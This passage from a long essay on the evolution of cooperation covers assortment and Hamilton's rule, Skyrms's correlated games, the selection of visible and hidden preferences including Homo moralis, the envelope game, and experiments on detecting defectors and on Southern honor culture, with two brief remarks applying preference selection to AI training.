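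A different rule for how types replace each other can change this. Suppose individuals copy the more successful of their two neighbors whenever that neighbor is doing better than they are. The defector next to the row averages 0.8, more than the 0.45 of its only cooperating neighbor, the one at the end of the row, so it doesn't switch. The cooperator at the end copies its inner neighbor, a cooperator with 0.9, so it doesn't switch either. The row therefore stays the same length.

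### How much assortment cooperation needs

In these examples, the advantage of cooperators in finding each other depends on how many there are or where they live. It is simpler to hold it constant. Let *r* now stand for assortment, the extra chance above random matching that an individual meets its own type. With probability *r* it meets its own type for certain, and otherwise it meets someone at random. Then

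*p*(C|C) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*
*p*(C|D) = (1 − *r*)*p*

The difference between the two is *r*, so assortment is the same quantity as the *r* in Hamilton's rule. Putting these chances into Jeffrey's formula gives

*F*(C) = 0.9 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]
*F*(D) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − *r*)*p*

Suppose first that cooperators are rare, so *p* is close to 0. A cooperator then gets 0.9*r*, since she meets another cooperator only through assortment. A defector gets 0.6. Cooperators can invade if 0.9*r* > 0.6, that is, if *r* > 2/3.

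Now suppose that nearly everyone cooperates, so *p* is close to 1. A cooperator gets 0.9. A rare defector gets 0.6 + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 1 − 0.4*r*, because assortment sometimes pairs him with another defector. Defectors cannot spread if 0.9 > 1 − 0.4*r*, that is, if *r* > 1/4.

Between these two values, cooperation can last once it is common but cannot start from a few individuals. Setting *F*(C) equal to *F*(D) gives the share of cooperators that it needs in order to grow:

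| Assortment (*r*) | Cooperators increase if they are more than |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | never |
| 0.4 | 80% of the population |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| above 0.67 | any share |

Hamilton's rule has a single threshold, *c*/*b*, because it treats the cost of helping as constant. In this game, cooperating with a defector costs 0.6 and cooperating with a cooperator costs only 0.1, so cooperation becomes easier to sustain as it spreads. Among full siblings, with an *r* of 1/2, cooperation could not spread from a few mutants, but it could persist if most siblings already cooperated.

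The detection example fits the same pattern. Its assortment is *p*/(1 + *p*), which is close to zero when cooperators are rare and approaches 1/2 when almost everyone cooperates. This is enough assortment to sustain cooperation once it is common, but not to establish it when it is rare.

These figures also agree with the earlier calculation for an EDT reasoner, who should cooperate if she is more than about 77% confident that the other player will choose as she does. In a population split evenly between the two types, cooperators do better if individuals meet their own type more than about 77% of the time, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.54.

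### Stability and efficiency

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no small group of mutants can invade a population that plays it. The usual tests for this assume random pairing, so Skyrms replaced them with one adapted from an idea that Jeffrey added to the second edition of his book in 1983. Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the act still looks best when you suppose that you have finally decided on it. For Skyrms, a strategy is *adaptively ratifiable* if it has above-average fitness in every mixed population where nearly everyone plays it, with fitness calculated by Jeffrey's formula. In the prisoner's dilemma above, only defection passes this test when *r* is below 1/4, and only cooperation passes when *r* is above 2/3. Between those values, both pass, and the starting population determines which one wins.

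Moving from a person to a population changes whether defecting is advantageous. Suppose you have decided to cooperate with someone who thinks as you do. Your decision is good evidence that she has decided to cooperate too, and it would still be good evidence if you then defected by accident. Defecting would bring you 1 instead of 0.9, so cooperation is not ratifiable for you in Jeffrey's sense. A mutant defector has no such advantage, because he meets other defectors more often than the cooperators around him do. Later research on reinforcement learning uses ratifiability in a sense closer to Jeffrey's.

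Skyrms's other main result concerns perfect correlation, where everyone meets only their own type. A strategy is *strictly efficient* if it earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against itself. Under perfect correlation, these are the only payoffs anyone receives, and they don't change as the population changes. A strictly efficient strategy therefore outgrows all the others from any starting point where it is present. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome for the population. If a job needs one leader and one follower, it will never get done when leaders meet only leaders and followers meet only followers.

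### Selection and the organism it selects

Under assortment, selection acts as if it followed EDT. It favors the type that does best given the partners it tends to meet, whether or not its behavior caused it to meet them. As with the herder's temper, the organism itself need not reason this way.

The result also doesn't show that it would be rational for a person in such a population to cooperate. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) credits the philosopher Elliott Sober, in a footnote, with the observation that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can evolve through correlation even though defecting is still rational. If a cooperator in a population with an assortment of 0.7 stops to think before a particular game, she should defect according to CDT, as in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and she gains if she does so just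 this once.

But her descendants would lose if they all inherited this way of thinking. They would defect, and they would meet other defectors much more often than their neighbors did. In a population of cooperators, they would average 0.72, while the cooperators would average 0.9. Selection would remove this way of reasoning even though CDT endorses every step of it.

An EDT reasoner might not do any better. If she already knows that she comes from a line of cooperators, she has already taken into account what her type implies about her partner. Defecting may then give her no new evidence about the partner, in which case EDT also favors defecting. A creature that cooperates out of loyalty, without reasoning about the choice, is not swayed by either argument.

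The comparison with EDT also depends partly on how one measures fitness. Biologists can count the offspring an individual actually has, including those that result from help by others of its type, or they can use Hamilton's *inclusive fitness*, which counts the effects of the individual's own behavior on itself and its relatives, weighting the effects on relatives by *r*. The two methods are mathematically equivalent. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that only inclusive fitness unambiguously separates causes from correlations, and compares its structure to CDT. The same selection process can therefore look evidential when one asks how well a type does on average, and causal when one asks what its members' behavior brings about.

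### Where the correlation comes from

Everything so far assumes that like meets like. D'Arms and colleagues objected that Skyrms had given little reason to expect this in his explanation of fair division. In the game he used, two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand, and neither gets any if the demands add up to more than the whole cake. Players can demand a third, a half or two thirds. With random pairing, a population may end up with everyone demanding half, but it may also settle into an even mixture of players who demand a third and players who demand two thirds. In that mixture everyone averages a third of the cake, and the rest is wasted. Skyrms showed that a correlation of 0.2 between partners' strategies practically eliminates this outcome.

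The critics accepted that genes cluster in families. But Skyrms wanted an explanation that also covered learning and cultural change, and they saw no general reason for people to meet their own type in those cases. They asked which players would want to. Players who demand half gain by finding each other. Modest players get their third from anybody, and greedy players get nothing from each other, so they have reason to avoid each other. In simulations where only the players who demanded half sought each other out, with a correlation of 0.2, the wasteful mixture returned as a possible outcome. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, about 67% more of the possible starting populations led to it. Reducing players' payoffs for being choosy added roughly another 13%.

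The objection has less force for a prisoner's dilemma with two types. Every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so if cooperators pair off with each other, defectors are left with their own kind. In the cake game, greedy players could turn to the modest ones, who didn't mind. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector who wants to avoid other defectors can only turn to cooperators, who want to avoid him. If he is better at finding them than they are at avoiding him, *r* becomes negative and cooperators do even worse than under random matching. So for people who choose their partners, assortment, like Frank's theory, depends on the ability to detect mimics.

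In a 2000 reply, *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms started from the principle that how much an equilibrium explains depends on the dynamics that lead to it. By then, he and Jason Alexander had found dynamics in which correlation arises by itself. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), they placed 10,000 individuals on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbors under the same rules as in the cake game. Each individual then copied its most successful neighbor if that neighbor had done better.

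Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, and the only exceptions began with fewer than 17 fair players in the population. With random pairing and the replicator dynamics, it had taken over in about 62%. It also took over faster, in an average of about 16 generations instead of 46. To find out whether the neighborhoods or the copying rule made the difference, Alexander and Skyrms gave each individual a new random set of eight neighbors in every generation. Equal division then took over in only 68% to 70% of runs.

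Fairness spreads at the border between two groups. A fair player one row back from the border has only fair neighbors and earns 40 dimes. Across the border, a player who demands six dimes has at least three fair neighbors, with whom he earns nothing, so he can earn 30 at most. The fair player facing him still earns 35, so he copies her. Fair players end up next to each other because people copy those nearby, without anyone arranging for them to meet.

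This answers the objection for creatures that imitate their neighbors, but not for people who think about what to demand. D'Arms and his colleagues had pointed out that a sensible person surrounded by modest players would be greedy.

The result also does not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, on the same grid and with the same copying rule, a straight border between cooperators and defectors does not move, so cooperation persists but does not spread as fairness does. A defector at the border plays three cooperators and five defectors and gets 6, while the cooperators he can see get 4.5, so he keeps defecting. The cooperators at the border can see others behind them who get 7.2, more than the defectors' 6, so they keep cooperating.

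### When neighbors are also rivals

Another drawback of living close to one's own kind is that neighbors' offspring may compete for the same places. Biologists overlooked this for almost thirty years after Hamilton's first papers. In 1992 Peter Taylor, and separately David Sloan Wilson and his colleagues, showed that this competition can undo the whole advantage of local cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen call this the *cancellation effect*.

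Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a neighbor with a relatedness of 1/2 can have three more. By Hamilton's rule the gene for doing so should spread, since 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. But if the area can support only so many animals, the net increase of two offspring must displace two others. If those would have been born to neighbors who are just as closely related, each had the same 1/2 chance of carrying the gene. The total is then −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the gene declines.

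Making the help more valuable doesn't change this. In general, the gene loses *c*, gains *rb* through the recipient, and loses *r*(*b* − *c*) through the displaced offspring:

−*c* + *rb* − *r*(*b* − *c*) = −*c*(1 − *r*)

The benefit *b* cancels out because other carriers of the gene lose whatever the recipient gains, leaving only the cost. Akdeniz and van Veelen's general condition is that animals must compete with individuals less closely related to them than those they can help. In the numerical example, the gene can still spread if more than half of the displaced offspring would have come from unrelated animals elsewhere. Recognizing siblings and seeking them out works for the same reason, since most animals compete with both siblings and strangers for most of their lives.

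The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 avoid the problem because the replicator equation compares each type with the average of the whole population, which assumes that individuals meet their own kind but compete with everybody. To predict whether cooperation will evolve in a real group, one therefore has to know whom its members compete with as well as the value of *r*.

This limits what assortment can explain about people. Akdeniz and van Veelen observe that members of human hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, although humans cooperate much more, and that people often help non-relatives. Culture might supply the missing assortment, because conformity makes members of a group more alike in behavior than in genes. But a similar cancellation effect applies to competition between groups. If a cooperative group mostly outcompetes its own offshoots,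 which share its norms, its success does little to spread those norms.

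## 1990 to 2015: selection of preferences, and what others can see of them

The cooperators in Skyrms's populations inherit cooperation as a fixed behavior, but people mostly choose what to do according to what they want and what they expect from others. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a model that includes this kind of choice. Agents inherit preferences and do whatever best satisfies them, but selection depends only on the material results. A hot-tempered herder who chases a thief is doing what he most wants to do, but his injuries still reduce his fitness.

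In the model, behavior adjusts quickly until the agents reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each agent best satisfies his own preferences given what the others do. Preferences change more slowly, as the types that earn more in these equilibria leave more descendants.

The theory of how preferences are selected is the part of evolutionary theory closest to a training process that shapes an AI system's goals. Such a system would act on its goals, and training would strengthen or weaken them according to the reward those actions led to.

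In Güth and Yaari's example, the players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocating was stable. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey the work that followed and ask when selection favors pure material self-interest. The answer depends mainly on whether others can see an agent's preferences and on who meets whom.

### Preferences that others can see

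Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a case in which two people fish the same lake. Someone who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* has a fitness of

(10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*²

The more one of them fishes, the less the other gets for his effort. If both care only about their own fitness, each puts in 4 and gets 16.

Now a newcomer arrives who minds each unit the other person gets as much as losing half a unit of her own. She fishes harder, partly to harm him. He can see her ill will, and since fishing now brings him less, he cuts back to about 3.87 while she puts in about 4.52. She ends up with 16.02 and he with 14.98. Her ill will benefits her because he fishes less in response to it, so it will spread in a population of selfish people.

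The spiteful type doesn't spread to everyone. Two spiteful people get only 14.81 each, less than a selfish person gets against one of them, and by these figures the type levels off at about 13% of the population. Milder ill will does better. Solving the same equations for any weight on the other's fitness gives a stable weight of −1/5. No other weight can invade a population that has it, and its members each get about 15.6 instead of 16.

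The opposite happens in a joint project, where each person's effort makes the other's more productive. If +*y*/2 replaces −*y*/2 in the formula, the stable weight is +1/3, and everyone gets 46.9, compared with 44.4 among selfish people. Selection on visible preferences therefore favors whatever preference leads other people to act in ways that benefit its owner, whether or not that preference is kind.

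Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed that the lake example generalizes. According to Alger, their result covers games in which each player picks a number from an open range and fitness is a smooth (three times differentiable) function of both numbers. In such games, some other preference can invade a population of fitness-maximizers. Alger and Weibull say that visible preferences destabilize self-interest in "virtually all games". The clear exception is a situation where nobody's result depends on what anyone else does, so there is nothing to gain by influencing others.

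### Preferences that others cannot see

If the newcomer looks like everyone else, the others keep putting in 4. Her ill will leads her to put in 4.5, and she gets 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish people get. A hidden preference can affect its owner's payoff only through her own actions, and selfish people already choose the action that maximizes their own payoff given what the others are doing.

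Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version of this in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences* (2001). Members of a population meet at random to play a game whose payoffs are fitness, but each acts on preferences that may differ from fitness. If selection depends on the fitness their actions earn, the overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with fitness as the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone defects.

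In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed that when preferences are hidden, self-interest withstands small disturbances in essentially any standard setting, and in many settings it wins from any starting point. Both results require the population to form many groups. Population size matters partly because a lone mutant in a small population never meets its own type, while everyone else sometimes meets the mutant. If *N* individuals pair off at random, assortment is then −1/(*N* − 1) instead of zero, and harming others can be advantageous even if nobody can anticipate it.

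In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya modeled randomly matched pairs playing a finite game, where players could have any preferences over the outcomes. Hidden preferences can be stable only if they lead to a Nash equilibrium in fitness. Any *strict* equilibrium, where a player who switched alone would lose fitness, can be stable. Mutual defection is strict because a player who switches alone to cooperation loses 0.6 in fitness.

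These theorems constrain behavior much more than motives. In a population of defectors, a player who defects out of hatred gets the same 0.6 as one who defects out of self-interest, so selection cannot separate them. The claim that selection returns to self-interest when preferences are hidden means that people will act as if self-interested in the situations where selection took place. In a new situation, the two players may behave quite differently.

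### Preferences that others can partly see

Real preferences are seldom fully visible or fully hidden. Norman (2004) reports in *Dynamically Stable Preferences* that the main results of Dekel and his colleagues still hold when preferences are almost fully visible or almost fully hidden, and that Heifetz and his colleagues found that preferences other than self-interest can survive selection when they are partly visible.

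The lake example shows how this can happen. Suppose people can see the newcomer's ill will in only some encounters. With a weight of −1/2, she gains 0.02 when they see it and loses 0.25 when they don't, so she does better than a selfish person only if it is visible about 91% of the time. With a weight of −1/10, she gains 0.04 and loses 0.01, so 19% is enough. As the weight shrinks, the loss shrinks faster than the gain, so some small amount of ill will is advantageous at any level of visibility above zero. Poor visibility therefore weakens the departure from self-interest in this example but doesn't eliminate it.

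Norman applied partial visibility to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player has a liking for one of the two actions, which adds a fixed amount to the value they place on it, and sees both players' likings with a small error. He found that cooperation can be stable if the dilemma is not "too bad", meaning that a player loses less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector. The payoffs used here meet this condition, since the losses are 0.1 and 0.6.

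With these payoffs, a liking for cooperation worth between 0.35 and 0.6 would work. If it is worth more than 0.35, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect prefers to cooperate, and in Norman's model a little uncertainty is enough to make players settle on that choice. If it is worth less than 0.6, she still defects against someone she can see is selfish, so a selfish mutant gets 0.6 while everyone else gets 0.9. The stability is weak, because likings of different strengths within the range all earn 0.9 and nothing restores the mix if it drifts.

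### Secret handshakes

All of this assumes that others see the preference itself. In a 1990 paper, the economist Arthur Robson considered what happens if they see only a signal. In a population where everyone defects, a mutant might appear with a gesture nobody else makes. It cooperates with anyone who makes the same gesture and defects against everyone else. It gets 0.6 against the others, as they do against each other, and 0.9 against its own kind. Even under random matching, mutants that make up a share *s* of the population average 0.6 + 0.3*s*, so they take over. Robson called this a secret handshake.

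The gesture is easy to fake. A second mutant can make it and then defect, scoring 1 against each cooperator, who scores 0. Once these mimics have spread, the gesture no longer signals cooperation and everyone scores 0.6 again, until a mutant with a new gesture appears. So Robson's argument shows that universal defection is unstable without showing that cooperation would last. For the same reason, Frank's theory needs signs that are hard to fake.

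When others can see the preference itself, nobody can copy the sign without having the preference, and the handshake becomes much more powerful. Dekel and his colleagues found that if preferences are visible and any preference is allowed, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that the players could not all do better by switching to the same other strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation.

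The result also shows that the mild ill will in the lake example, a weight of −1/5, was stable only against other fixed weights. A mutant could treat everyone else as they treat each other, but reduce its effort to 3.33 with its own kind. Two such mutants would get 16.7 each instead of 15.6.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticizes earlier two-level models for restricting the possible preferences in a way that rules out secret handshakes. It also objects that agents in these models always do what is best by their preferences, given what they believe about the other player, which excludes agents committed to an action whatever they believe. Once a model includes such agents, maximizing a utility that gives weight to others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy. The dispositions that selection favors can therefore depend on which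 ones arise.

### Homo moralis

The results for hidden preferences assumed that people meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden and let people meet their own type more often than chance. They put almost no restriction on what people could want, beyond requiring that preferences vary continuously with what the players do. One family of preferences stood out. Write π(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff from doing *x* when the other person does *y*. *Homo moralis* chooses *x* to maximize

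(1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*)

The first part is self-interest. The second is what she would get if the other person did the same as she does. Alger and Weibull relate this part to Kant's rule of acting only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she ignores what the other person actually does.

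In the prisoner's dilemma used here, her preferences work out as follows:

| The other player | Value to her of cooperating | Value to her of defecting | She cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | 0.9*k* | 0.6 | *k* > 2/3 |
| cooperates | 0.9 | (1 − *k*) × 1 + *k* × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4*k* | *k* > 1/4 |

These are the two levels of assortment found earlier for behavior, 2/3 for cooperation to invade and 1/4 for it to last. The match is no accident. Suppose nearly everyone does *x* and a rare mutant does *y*. With assortment *r*, the mutant averages

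(1 − *r*) × π(*y*, *x*) + *r* × π(*y*, *y*)

This is the utility of Homo moralis with *k* equal to *r*. A population with those preferences already does what scores highest by this formula, so a mutant that does anything else does worse.

The theorem assumes that the population is very large, that people have no say in whom they meet, and that behavior is in equilibrium. Under these conditions, Homo moralis with *k* = *r* is stable against every type that behaves differently, provided it has only one best response to its own type's behavior. The converse also assumes that, for any given action, mutants that always take that action can arise. A preference that leads to a single settled behavior is then unstable if Homo moralis with *k* = *r* would not settle on that behavior.

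In the prisoner's dilemma, this drives out selfish players only when *r* is above 2/3. Below that, Homo moralis players defect if the others do, so they act the same way as the members of a selfish population, and that population can persist.

An EDT reasoner who believed that her partner would copy her with probability *r*, and otherwise do *y*, would arrive at the same formula, but she would lose her reason to cooperate once she knew what her partner would do. Homo moralis with *k* above 2/3 cooperates even with a known defector, getting 0 when she could have had 0.6. This is a commitment in the sense used here, and she would keep it on reflection because it comes from a preference rather than a belief about her partner.

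She is not an altruist, though. In the clone game where Hamilton's shortcut failed, an altruist would defect against a cooperator. Homo moralis with *k* = 1 cooperates, since 3 each is better than 2 each. (If she can randomize, she does better still by cooperating two times in three, which would bring 3.33 each if both did it.)

People can also do worse with Homo moralis than with a selfish person. Alger and Weibull imagine a country where people play a two-action game in pairs. If both players choose the same action, they get nothing. If they differ, whoever chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. Everyone there chooses the first action and gets nothing. A selfish visitor chooses the second, because 1 is better than 0, and each local who meets him gets 2. A fully altruistic visitor does the same. Homo moralis with *k* = 1 chooses each action half the time, since that would be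 best if everyone did it, so the locals who meet her average only 1.

In one of Alger and Weibull's illustrations of assortment, a business school changes its ethics teaching and influences 40 students in a class of 100. Half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. An influenced student then has about a 20% chance of a partner who shares the new values, even though nobody can see anyone's values. That level of assortment is below the 25% that cooperation needs to last in the prisoner's dilemma used here.

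If people can tell which situation they are in, the theory predicts a separate degree of morality for each. The same person could be highly moral with family, where assortment is high, and quite selfish in an anonymous market, or moral toward her own group and selfish toward outsiders. Paying her to do the right thing would change her behavior but not the degree of morality that selection favors, which depends only on who meets whom.

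### Cooperating without looking

Visibility can also work if others see how a person decides, even if they can't see the person's preferences. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this with their envelope game in *Cooperate without looking* (2015).

In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope that contains her temptation to defect, which is usually low and occasionally high. She may look inside before choosing whether to cooperate. The second player sees whether she looked and what she did, then either ends the relationship or continues it. If he continues, another round follows with probability *w*. He gains when she cooperates, but loses so much when she defects that he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

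Suppose cooperation brings her 1 per round and *w* is 0.8, so a lasting relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. Defecting brings 10 in one round out of five on average, and 2 in the others. If she looks and finds 10, she will take it, because 10 is more than 5, so she will sooner or later betray a partner who tolerates looking. If he instead leaves anyone who looks, looking ends the relationship, and she might as well defect whatever she finds, which brings 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average. That is less than 5, so she does better to leave the envelope shut and cooperate.

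In general, people who cooperate without looking at the temptation can keep cooperating if the relationship is worth at least the average temptation. If they look, the relationship must be worth at least the highest temptation. In this example the average is 3.6 and the highest is 10, so when the relationship is worth between 3.6 and 10, people can cooperate only if they don't look. Above 10, cooperation can last even if they look, so their partners have no reason to mind.

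Hoffman and colleagues also simulated the game with the replicator dynamics, starting from many random mixtures of strategies. The populations settled on cooperation without looking, cooperation whether or not people looked, or defection, in line with these conditions. Defection was always a possible outcome. Cooperation without looking is stable only if enough partners leave those who look, about 56% with the numbers above. Below that share, a player can profit by looking first and then defecting only when the temptation is high.

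It is less clear what keeps up the share of partners who would mind if someone looked. While nobody looks, they do no better than partners who wouldn't mind, so their share could drift down. Hoffman and colleagues reply that even a small chance of someone looking makes it worthwhile to notice. That is convincing if most people who look are ready to betray, but less so if many of them would have cooperated anyway.

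The envelope game differs from Frank's explanation in what must be hard to fake. It requires only that people be unable to look while appearing not to, whereas Frank's explanation requires that people in love today be unable to defect tomorrow. The envelope game's requirement is easier to believe, because someone who weighs whether to cooperate often has to ask questions or hesitate, which others can notice. Still, a person who could look in secret would benefit from doing so, so this model also leaves room for mimics.

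It also requires less of people than Frank's theory does. A player who leaves the envelope shut never acts against her interest, given what she knows, because the relationship is worth more than the average temptation. Only someone who knew that this envelope held a 10 could tell that she gave up more by cooperating than she would get back. She commits by not looking, and this benefits her only because she and her partner expect to meet again. The theory is closer to Trivers's in relying on repeated meetings. Hoffman and colleagues credit him with the underlying idea that people should distrust amends made out of calculation.

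They extend the argument to interactions that seem to happen only once. In a variant of the game, the player can look to find out how likely another round is. People may then do best by never considering whether others will be able to repay them, and so they cooperate even when nobody will. They also describe anger as "punishing without looking", because an angry person doesn't consider how much revenge will harm him, and others who know this are careful not to provoke him.

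### What visibility and assortment can each support

Visibility and assortment can each favor dispositions that lead people to act at a loss to themselves, but they favor different ones. A visible disposition benefits its owner through other people's reactions, so visibility can support threats as well as promises, and ill will as well as goodwill. Assortment doesn't depend on reactions, but it requires the act to benefit others of the same type. When the herder takes revenge, he loses two goats and the thief loses five. The benefit *b* in Hamilton's rule is therefore negative, so a hidden vengeful temper isn't favored even if its owner meets his own type more often. Guilt and loyalty could have spread through either visibility or assortment, but a vengeful temper depends much more on being seen.

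When people choose their partners and can see each other's preferences, they sort into like-minded pairs. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), the preferences that prevail then combine a liking for one's own kind with a liking for efficient play. If preferences are hidden, people need a stronger incentive to seek out their own kind, and only a more extreme partiality to their own kind, which the paper calls parochialism, can prevail.

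According to the models, the outcome for an AI system in training depends on whether anyone responds to its goals and whether it interacts with copies of itself. If neither is true, the models predict that the system will behave in a way that maximizes its own reward, but not what goals it will have.

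## 1993 to 2021: evidence on revenge, honor and the detection of trustworthy people

In the models, selection for commitment depends on how well people can judge each other, which experiments can test. Other research has examined whether anger, revenge and trust in real people look like products of commitment or of something simpler.

### Predicting a partner's choice

Robert Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reported the best-known test in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students who had not met talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that each would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate, and no player would find out what a particular partner had chosen. Each player also predicted what the other two would do.

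The 99 students made 198 predictions. About 74% of all choices were to cooperate. When a player had predicted cooperation, the partner cooperated about 81% of the time. When the player had predicted defection, the partner defected about 57% of the time, roughly twice the overall rate of 26%.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with Frank's experiment and two other replications, for a total of nearly 1,400 predictions. They left out players who openly said they would defect, whom partners always predicted correctly. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who will cooperate, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who will defect. Pure guessing gives a ratio of 1. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

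The results varied a lot between studies. The first of the three new studies gave a ratio of 0.90, no better than guessing. The third gave 4.0, but its players knew that their choices would be revealed, so some may have cooperated to protect their reputations. Without that study, the pooled ratio was 1.99.

In Manson, Gervais and Kline's *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for 10 minutes before they were told about the game and played it. They guessed 109 of 206 choices correctly, when chance would have given about 108. About 87% of the guesses matched what the guesser had just done to the same partner, so people may have been projecting their own intentions. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face did not predict defection, although an earlier study had linked them to selfish play. Once the guesser's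 own choice was taken into account, people were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

Manson and colleagues argue that players who can discuss the game beforehand are detecting lies rather than defectors. If so, the positive results show that people can sometimes tell whether a promise is sincere, which is a narrower skill than recognizing honest people in general. This would still give some support to Frank's theory, which holds that guilt makes promises believable.

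### Is this accurate enough?

For Frank's argument to hold, people must do more than beat chance at telling cooperators from defectors. An odds ratio of 2.19 could mean, for example, that players trusted 80% of cooperators and 65% of defectors. In the earlier example with mimics, honest people disappeared once more than about 18% of cheats passed as honest. Frank's own experiment was more favorable to his argument, but its figures still imply that players trusted about 60% of those who later defected and 89% of those who cooperated.

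We can also convert these rates into assortment. Suppose a population is split evenly between cooperators and defectors, and people pair only with others who received the same verdict. With rates of 80% and 65%, cooperators make up 55% of the trusted group and 36% of the distrusted group. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then about 51% for a cooperator and 49% for a defector, so assortment is only about 0.03. With the rates from Frank's experiment, it is about 0.11. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperation needs assortment of at least 0.25 to last, even when it is already common.

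This calculation is based on a single judgment of a stranger, but people usually choose business partners and friends after knowing them for longer. Frank's lost-envelope example involved someone the reader already knew. There is little evidence on acquaintances. In one of the replications, a small group of people who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but in the first new study by Sparks and colleagues, another small group of acquaintances was right 70% of the time, when chance would have given 74.5%.

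The experiments also didn't let players refuse to play, which is the decision for which detection matters most. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that reading a partner's intentions doesn't change the best choice for someone who has to play, but becomes valuable when she can walk away. The experiments therefore show that strangers give away some information about their intentions, but not that people use it well enough for honesty to survive among cheats.

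### Honor where nobody else protects property

People can also judge someone's temper from his past actions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, in *Culture of Honor* (1996), describe societies where a man's standing depends on his readiness to answer insults and thefts with violence. They trace this to herding, because herds are much easier to steal than crops and herders often live far from any court or sheriff. In such a place, a man who lets an insult pass suggests that he might let a theft pass too. On this account, honor is a reputation for retaliating, which deters theft where there is little policing.

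Nisbett and Cohen argued that herders from Scotland and Ulster brought these norms to the American South, where the law was weak, and that the norms persisted after herding declined. They noted that white men in the South had higher rates of killings that began as arguments than white men elsewhere in the country, but not of killings committed during other crimes.

Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested whether the norms survived in *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (1996). Their subjects were male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. An accomplice bumped into each man in a corridor and swore at him. In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged that 65% of the insulted northerners were more amused than angry, while 85% of the insulted southerners were more angry than amused. In the second, the stress hormone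 cortisol rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners, and testosterone rose by 12% and 6% respectively.

The third experiment added a game of chicken. After the insult, a second accomplice, a very large man, walked toward the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners stepped aside when he was about nine feet away if they had not been insulted, but waited until he was about three feet away if they had. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted. The large man had not insulted anyone, so the offender did not learn anything from a student standing firm against him.

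These experiments show that northern and southern men react differently to an insult, but they don't show that herding caused the difference. The southerners tested may also be unusual, since they chose a northern university. Chu, Rivera and Loftin re-examined homicide rates in southern counties in *Herding and Homicide* (2000) and did not find the support for the herding explanation that Nisbett had reported. Pauline Grosjean, in *A History of Violence* (2014), found higher homicide rates today where more Scots and Scots-Irish had settled by 1790, but only in the South, and most clearly where institutions had been weak. Her finding fits the theory's claim about absent authority better than its claim about herding.

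Similar norms of revenge and honor appear in places with and without herding. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) lists Mediterranean herding societies, tribal Montenegro and poor neighborhoods in American cities.

It is harder to show that the reputation protects the people who have it. In a study of roughly 900 adolescent boys that McCullough and colleagues cite, those who agreed that insults call for violence took part in more violence a year later. In a 2006 study of African American adolescents, Stewart, Schreck and Simons found that those who adopted the code of the street became victims of violence more often. If many young men are trying to build the same reputation, each may attract challenges from the others. A known temper was enough to keep the herder's neighbor away because he only wanted goats, but a rival who wants a reputation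 for toughness may prefer an opponent who already has one.

Much honor violence also isn't commitment in the strict sense. A man who fights over a small insult in front of witnesses may gain more from his reputation later than he loses in the fight. If so, someone who considered only his own long-term interests would fight too.

### Rejected offers and repaid trust

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) use behavior in games to compare the commitment account with explanations based on kinship, repeated dealings and group norms. People respond differently to the same division of money depending on how it came about, which they should not do if they had evolved a fixed concern for others' payoffs, as in models of kinship. In the ultimatum game, responders reject fewer low offers when a computer generates them, and fewer when the proposer's only alternative is even less equal. In a trust game run by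 James Cox, trustees returned more money to a person who had chosen to send it than to a person who had been given no choice.

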